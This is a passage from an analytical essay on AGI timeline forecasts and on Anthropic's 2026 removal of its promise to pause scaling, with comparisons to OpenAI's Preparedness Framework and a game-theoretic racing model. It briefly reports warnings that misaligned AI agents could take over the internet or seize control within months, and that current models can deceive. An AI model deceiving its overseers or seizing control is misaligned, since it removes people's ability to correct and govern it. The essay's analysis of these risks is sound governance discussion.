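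OpenAI has an obvious interest in appearing close to AGI. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) points out that the June plan appeared on the day OpenAI confidentially filed for a share sale, and that the company tends to publish a grand vision whenever it takes a big commercial step. That may explain the plan's timing, but it doesn't show that the predicted date is wrong. Altman has also been too cautious in the past. He said on the podcast that in early 2025 OpenAI feared its revenue would not keep up with the computing power it was buying, so it spread its efforts across consumer apps and media. Revenue then grew faster than anyone had expected.

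In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields could be one or two years away, or considerably further, but he gave no probabilities. Since then he has written more about speed than about dates. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). That month he also told CBS News that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"*, 2026). By the end of November he thought AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

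Anthropic, like OpenAI, was moving towards a share sale that autumn, and talk of rapid progress helps to sell shares. But Amodei was using such talk to argue that his own industry should slow down, which is an unusual way to attract investors. A cynic could answer that slowing every company down would suit one that was already ahead.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more cautious. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists him as giving about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. He generally uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including coming up with new scientific ideas, which is a high bar. Google can also pay for his laboratory out of its other businesses, so he has less need to excite investors. In the same list, Elon Musk, the head of xAI, expects AGI by the end of 2026, and Andrej Karpathy,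 a founding member of OpenAI, puts it about a decade away. The list's figures need some care, since it gives 2040 as the median from the survey by Grace and colleagues, who reported 2047.

### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

The scorecard post is about *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he too stood to gain if others adopted his view. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

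He began by comparing GPT-2, from 2019, which had roughly the abilities of a preschool child, with GPT-4, from 2023, which had those of a clever high-school student. Over those years, the computing power used to train the best models had grown about 3.2-fold a year. Better algorithms had multiplied effective compute by about the same factor each year. Together, these gave about tenfold growth a year in effective compute, or 10,000-fold over four years. Aschenbrenner's range for the four years after GPT-4 ran from a thousandfold to a millionfold. He then added what he called unhobbling, changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools and time to reason. He concluded that by 2027 AI would make another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student.

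Much of the essay's persuasiveness comes from a comparison with schoolchildren that nobody can test. Computing power and efficiency can be measured at least roughly, but the distance from a high-school student to a researcher can't, and nothing guarantees that the same multiple of effective compute will cover it.

His intermediate predictions have done fairly well, though some ran late. He was right that chatbots would turn into agents. By OpenAI's account, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. He was probably too optimistic about hardware. He expected the largest training clusters of 2026 to match about a million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip when he wrote, but OpenAI built Astra with more than 100,000 chips. Newer chips are more powerful, so the shortfall is smaller than the difference in chip counts. He also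 calculated that if OpenAI's revenue kept doubling every six months, it would reach $10 billion a year by late 2024 or early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. The deadline for his main prediction is still a year away, and OpenAI's own target date for an automated researcher is just after it.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each questionnaire in the first three surveys, so they gave their answers some thought. Most panellists have less at stake in when AGI arrives than a chief executive does, but most also lack inside knowledge of the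 companies.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 wave, the superforecasters' median for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts', on the same assumption that AGI arrives this century. The wording of the question makes these dates later. The institute asked when more than half of its own panellists would agree that AGI existed, so the forecasts include the time needed to convince them. The system also has to be on sale. An AGI that a company kept to itself for a year would not count, although that is the case that worries Kokotajlo most. And because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, a single one that was hard to automate could delay the date. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as the year a commercial system outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, and it is hard to know which version panellists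 had in mind.

An earlier wave had a worse problem, which *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked forecasters what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each description fitted best. It then reported those percentages as the probability of each outcome. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote, but the report would have recorded a 30% chance of rapid progress. titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 models, explained the error in full, and the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because forecasters give the probability of a majority.

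The institute reported no comparable AGI date from 2025, so we can't tell whether the panel's timelines have shortened. Its estimate of AI's importance by 2040 did rise, on a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now see a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will exist by 2039, so many of them apparently expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the institute's definition of AGI.

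The panel's shorter-range answers are harder to defend. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability stood at an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the two forecasts imply that the horizon would double only about once every three years after 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the current doubling time at about four months. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but the experts seem either to have expected a sharp slowdown or to have missed that their answers implied one.

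The panel also answered six months before METR's findings about Anthropic. Some of its members have presumably moved since then, though nobody has published a new median. The main forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecaster | Made or reported | Milestone | Date | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | June 2026 | AI does a considerable share of OpenAI's research alongside its staff | March 2028 | OpenAI filed for a share sale the same day |
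| Amodei | January 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, perhaps much later | Sells AI, and wants rules that slow it |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | About 50% by 2030 | Sells AI, but with Google's money behind him |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | February 2026 | AGI by the site's own definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Mostly reputation |
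| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI is on sale | 2050, if before 2100 | Mixed; some work in the industry |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Mostly reputation |

### How forecasters did on 2025

At the turn of 2025 the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the coming year. Most were fairly new to the field, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

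| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
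| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The mathematics forecast looks remarkably accurate, partly because of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey and raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%, so anyone who answered late was predicting a much smaller increase. The forecasters were less accurate about risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did.

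The forecasters were furthest off on revenue. They predicted little more than half the true total, even though they had some of the shortest timelines anywhere. Epoch AI thinks they started from an outdated figure and assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew about 4.8 times.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later, so the year's results don't show whose timeline is right. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about what high benchmark scores mean for real work, and could continue to disagree however many record scores AI systems achieve.

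### The case for slower arrival and slower effects

The best-known sceptics no longer argue that AI has stalled. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, supports this view with the history of factory electrification. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt them around many small motors and retrained their workers. A better motor would not have sped this up much. Similarly, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic system still has to settle who is liable for its mistakes, reorganise its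 clinics and persuade doctors to rely on it.

Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. The gap might keep growing because developers can't grade open-ended work automatically. For example, they can't have a model make millions of merger decisions and reward each success. The results take years to appear, depend on many other factors, and can't be compared with what would have happened without the merger. Much of what experienced people know about such decisions was also never written down, so models can't learn it from text. If AGI means matching the best experts at nearly everything, its arrival could depend on the tasks with the least training data.

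Hardware is another constraint. Training budgets have grown enormously within a few years, but they can't keep growing at that rate, because they would eventually exceed the output of whole economies. New chip factories and power stations also take years to build. Aschenbrenner himself argued that the 2020s were unusual for this reason. If AGI doesn't arrive during the present surge in spending, each later year will bring less progress, and the wait could be long. This is one reason forecasts have a long tail of later dates.

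Experiments in the physical world take time no matter who designs them. For example, a trial to find out whether patients are still healthy after five years takes five years. Even Amodei, who thinks AI is already speeding up its own development, expects AI to need another 5 to 10 years to cure most major diseases.

Slow organisations and slow trials delay the effects of AI on the rest of the world, but someone could fully accept those delays and still expect AGI in 2028. Scarce feedback and scarce chips could delay AGI itself. People often cite all four together as if they supported one late date.

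Sceptics also have good reason to check impressive announcements. In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues discussed one such claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and argued for independent evaluation. The same caution applies to OpenAI's research intern.

### Replies, and what 2026 has overtaken

Companies that build AI are the organisations least likely to suffer from slow adoption, because their staff want the tools, work alongside the people who build them, and don't need approval from a body such as a hospital board. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It also said that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The amount of code shipped is a crude measure of research,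 but the increase shows how quickly one organisation changed the way it works. Kapoor and his co-authors accept that AI might automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether it does.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, one of the weaker replies, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but wishful thinking could also make short timelines popular, since many investors would like those to be true.

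Several older sceptical arguments have become harder to defend over the past year. One was that language models could only recombine what people had already written, and so would never do original mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Another argument was that models fail on puzzles unlike anything in their training data, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against it. OpenAI's figures, which show loss falling faster in 2026 than before, are evidence against claims that pretraining had stopped producing gains. The 2025 experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down tested an earlier generation of tools.

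The argument about open-ended work has held up better. Kapoor and his co-authors would predict success in mathematics and puzzles, because someone can check the answers. Astra's weaker results on office work also fit their view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thought most of the 2025 results supported him. Revenue was the exception, because customers were paying for AI sooner than either camp expected, and this counts somewhat against Kapoor and his co-authors too.

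Patel has since changed his mind and, according to Mowshowitz, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, went further in November and warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks many of these revisions came late, since the companies had been describing their internal pace for months before METR confirmed it. He also worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Someone whose forecast moves by years because of one report was probably too confident in the old forecast, and is perhaps too confident in the new one.

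### Would more time make responsible conduct easier?

How much a later date would help depends on which models researchers can study in the extra years. Amodei thinks pausing in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Working on their alignment, he writes, would have been like trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do show the behaviour researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping safety researchers.

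They disagree about the amount of time, but on either view it matters when in AI's development that time comes. If AGI arrives in 2045 after steady progress, developers could spend fifteen years working with systems that are nearly as capable as experts but not yet dangerous, which would give researchers a long time to study something close to the dangerous systems. But progress could instead stall at about today's level until somebody finds a missing idea in 2044, with AGI following a year later. Researchers would then have learned a lot about models like Astra, but they would have about as little time with dangerous systems as if AGI came in 2027.

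Longer timelines would help legislators. California's whistleblower protections took effect about a year and a half after OpenAI's former staff asked for a right to warn, which is quick for a law but slow if AGI is due in 2027. Kapoor and his co-authors call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Better-defended computer networks and stronger public institutions would reduce the damage a careless company could do, but they take years to build.

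Longer timelines may not improve the companies' incentives. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly ran short of computing power when even Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was several years away. When AGI seems distant, companies can more easily excuse each small shortcut, because no single model seems dangerous enough to justify losing customers over it. If AGI takes longer, more competitors could also emerge as the methods spread, and more companies would then have to agree before any could slow down without falling behind. But courts and regulators would also have more time to catch a careless company.

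Even if AI affects the economy late, the companies might not get any of this extra time. If AI takes over AI research first, a developer could have to decide in 2027 or 2028 whether to stop or continue, while most hospitals and law firms were still working out how to use the models they already had. Mowshowitz wants plans that can cope with superintelligence in 2027 and still work if it takes longer. A company that has promised to pause at a certain capability, whenever it arrives, has at least the outline of such a plan.

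## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop making its models more capable if its safety measures fell behind. It removed the promise on 24 February 2026. The company said it had so far managed to put the safeguards it needed in place at reasonable cost.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

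Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous biological materials. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It postponed defining Level 4, but promised to define that level's warning signs before training any Level 3 model.

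For each level, Anthropic had to have certain security measures in place before training such a model, and further measures, such as filters against misuse, before anyone could use it. If it couldn't meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so Anthropic couldn't avoid a pause by using the same chips more efficiently. Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

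A promise to pause also requires tests that give warning in time. Anthropic planned to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the warning threshold would be 100. A model at 99 units would pass, and the next test, at 396 units, would give the warning while the model was still well short of 600.

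If a model triggered the warning test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If the test was sound, training could not resume until the company had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, Anthropic would put its weights in secure storage, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

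Anthropic evidently expected that a pause might be expensive and that rivals might carry on. It promised to manage its finances so it could afford one. It also wrote that another company's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

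### Two years of loosening

Anthropic rewrote the policy several times before it removed the promise. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold margin and began testing every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its Level 3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic thought the misuse it worried about was more likely to come from many people tricking the model than from someone stealing it.

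All these versions still required a pause, but in October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote that reversed its 2023 position on rivals. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to admit how high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic removed the promise to pause about sixteen months after adding this exception for competition.

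### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for AI that could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor the developer's own chief executive could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to start ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results. It calls many of these plans public goals rather than hard commitments.

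Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model this capable and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations.

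Anthropic kept its Level 3 protections, a senior official responsible for the policy, and a channel for anonymous complaints. It also kept a ban on exit agreements like those that had stopped former OpenAI staff from speaking about safety. The main addition was a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. METR could challenge Anthropic's August claim about the pace of its research partly because the new policy required the company to publish a report.

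| | If the company's safeguards aren't ready | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Use interim measures, or else restrict release and pause training | May lower its safeguards, if it admits the total risk and presses for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delay only in the two situations above; may consider it in others | No promise to stop alone |
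| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at the High level; safeguards during development too at the Critical level | May lower its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons alongside the new policy. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

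Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND study that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Finally, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this hadn't happened yet. Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider a blunter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

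The government's slowness was new information, but Anthropic had already considered the danger from rivals in 2023 and promised to hold to its standards anyway. The argument that some safeguards are impossible is also weaker than it first looks, because a promise to pause until safeguards are ready matters most when they are hard to develop. Under the 2023 policy, if nobody could protect a model from theft by a hostile state, Anthropic was not to build it yet.

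Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change openly. It would have been easier to keep the promise and define Levels 4 and 5 so weakly that it would never have to pause, but Anthropic said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. The 2023 policy allowed the board to amend it, and Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that the company never said the text was permanent. But outsiders had little reason to value a commitment that Anthropic could cancel once it expected to be hurt by keeping it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some have stopped giving any weight to AI companies' safety commitments. Mowshowitz also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it can't.

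### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, for cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the clause in a short paragraph, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had drawn criticism. To use the exception, OpenAI must confirm the danger, announce any change, and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework also requires it to share information supporting its claim that it is still more protective than the rival.

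The reasoning resembles that of Anthropic's earlier footnote. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing to give the same help protects few people. The clause does stop OpenAI from lowering its standards to those of the worst developer, but it lets that developer's standards determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the clause applies, at a time when a strict decision would lose it customers.

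On paper, the 2025 framework also contained a commitment closer to Anthropic's old promise. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, or in its ability to improve AI, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The threshold for self-improvement was high. AI would have to do the work of a superhuman research scientist or, for several months running, produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages, and concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

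The cybersecurity rule was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was pausing some work on the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards. By then the company was also rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later the company released the model with stronger safeguards.

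So a leading company did slow down without waiting for its rivals, and accepted a real disadvantage by doing so. But less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. A delay that short is unlikely to lose a company its place among the leading developers, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the safeguards took a year.

### Why it is hard to stop alone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure on such promises. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

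A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, one of the two values that Armstrong and colleagues plot. If the leader chooses complete safety, the other team can win with a safety level of 0.79. That gives it a payoff of 0.79, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win. The leader can retake first place by lowering its own safety to 0.98, which looks like a tiny sacrifice. The other team then lowers its safety again, and so on.

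The cuts end when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. To win from there, the rival would have to go below 0.2, for a payoff of at most 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it also gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by cutting further. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
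|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

A smaller lead therefore results in less safety, even though the same team wins every time. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 42% at an enmity of 0.5 and 67% at an enmity of 1, or 83% with five teams at an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. If neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 is only 50%.

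The paper doesn't consider a leader that promises complete safety and keeps the promise, but the outcome follows from its assumptions. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is about 20%, compared with 60% in the race. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, keeping the promise makes disaster more likely. The rival wins with a safety level just under 0.6, so the chance of disaster is about 40%, compared with 20% in the race, where the leader would have won with a safety level of 0.8.

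This partly contradicts Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In the model, the claim is true when the careful company is far ahead but false when the race is close. Anthropic's current policy is the reverse of what this suggests, because it promises a delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead and leaves the company free to continue when rivals are close. The policy makes sense as a description of when a company can delay without losing too much. But at an enmity of 0.5, a company with a lead of 0.5 or more would choose complete safety anyway, so a promise to do so adds nothing.

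Several of the model's assumptions fit today's companies well. A handful of them are competing, the leaders are close together, and each can see roughly how the others are doing from public benchmarks. Safety takes resources from development, as OpenAI's 20% compute pledge shows. If AI can soon do AI research, being first could be worth a great deal.

Other assumptions in the model don't match real AI development. The model has one finish line and one winner, but real companies release a new AI system every few months and can learn from accidents that fall short of a disaster. Some safety work also makes a product better, since businesses don't want an AI that ignores instructions. The basic model also leaves out the agreements that companies can sign and the rules that governments can impose on all of them.

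The model's most important assumption for Anthropic's case is that every team understands the danger and cuts only as much safety as it needs to win. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary might take no precautions. If Anthropic stepped aside for such a rival, the chance of disaster in the model would be 100%. Much of the disagreement over whether one company should pause alone is about how careless the other companies are.

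### The share sale

Anthropic sold its shares to the public on 19 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise. The Associated Press reported that it was the biggest initial public offering ever, with 980 million shares sold at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week and then climbed to about 45% above that price by 4 December.

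A share sale could make a pause easier, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in the bank can survive for a long time without a new model. But investors who pay high prices for shares expect fast growth, and the employees who would have to recommend a pause often own shares too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to plan its finances for a possible pause, but its 2026 policy contains no such promise.

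Before the sale, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had reported that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled already.

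### What the threshold triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. In that case, automation must also be plausibly responsible for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must be likely. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so if chips and algorithms together normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, Anthropic would need to see or expect growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

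The May 2025 policy already counted a projected doubling as well as an observed one, so the word "expect" was not added later to soften the announcement. However, Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July 2026. It no longer counts cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough that overall progress stays level.

Meeting the threshold triggers the security research, record-keeping and alignment tests in Anthropic's own plan, but does not oblige the company to stop. If a risk report on a model past the threshold has important passages removed, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

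The two promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close or strong evidence that all its rivals have the danger under control. Neither promise applies in what is now the most likely situation, where rivals are close and nobody outside them knows how good their safeguards are.

The 2023 policy would probably have had a much larger effect. Anthropic's early guess at the definition of Level 4 included autonomous AI research, and the company had promised not to train models past a level's warning signs until that level's security measures were in place.

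On a favourable reading, Anthropic did what a safety framework is supposed to make a company do. It gave its warning early, based on a forecast. It did so in a legal document where a mistake would be risky, nine days before the largest share sale in history. Waiting until the doubling was beyond dispute would have been easier, and nobody could have proved that the warning was late.

Critics can point out that Anthropic gave up very little by making the announcement. Telling investors that its product is about to improve twice as fast would not obviously hurt its share price. Because the announcement was about future models, Anthropic also did not have to withdraw its August statement that its pace had not yet doubled. This may have postponed some obligations too, because the outside review depends on the company concluding that a particular model has crossed the threshold. Both readings fit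 the known facts. Anthropic's next risk report should help distinguish them, because it must cover whether the company thinks it has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends to others.

### Is it better to have a careful company at the front?

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the removal of the promise to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the Center had counted more than a thousand signatures. The people who signed range from safety researchers to those who want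 AI to go faster, so they presumably disagree about what a safe company would do. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, had also said the company wasn't acting responsibly.

Anthropic still argues that dropping out would leave developers who care less about safety in the lead. If that is right, it is not hypocritical for the company to warn against a race while taking part in it. But the argument depends on several assumptions.

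The argument against pausing assumes that Anthropic's rivals will reach the same point at about the same time whatever it does. This was easier to believe when Anthropic was following OpenAI. If its progress has doubled, it may now be ahead, and rivals will spend more to keep up. Anthropic removed passages from METR's report because they could speed up other developers, so it apparently thinks it knows things those developers don't. A larger lead would mean that a pause gained more time.

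It must also improve how other companies behave, and the evidence that it does is fairly good. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies copied its filters against biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that had given up frontier AI could hardly have had this influence. But if rivals copied Anthropic when it promised to pause, they can also copy it now that it has withdrawn the promise.

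The hardest condition to check is that Anthropic will act differently from its rivals when caution is a heavy burden. So far it has mostly shown that it will accept moderate burdens, such as the Level 3 safeguards and METR's access. When it foresaw a burden that might threaten its position, it changed the policy. The decision is defensible, but it removed the clearest evidence outsiders could have used to tell a careful leading developer from an ordinary one.

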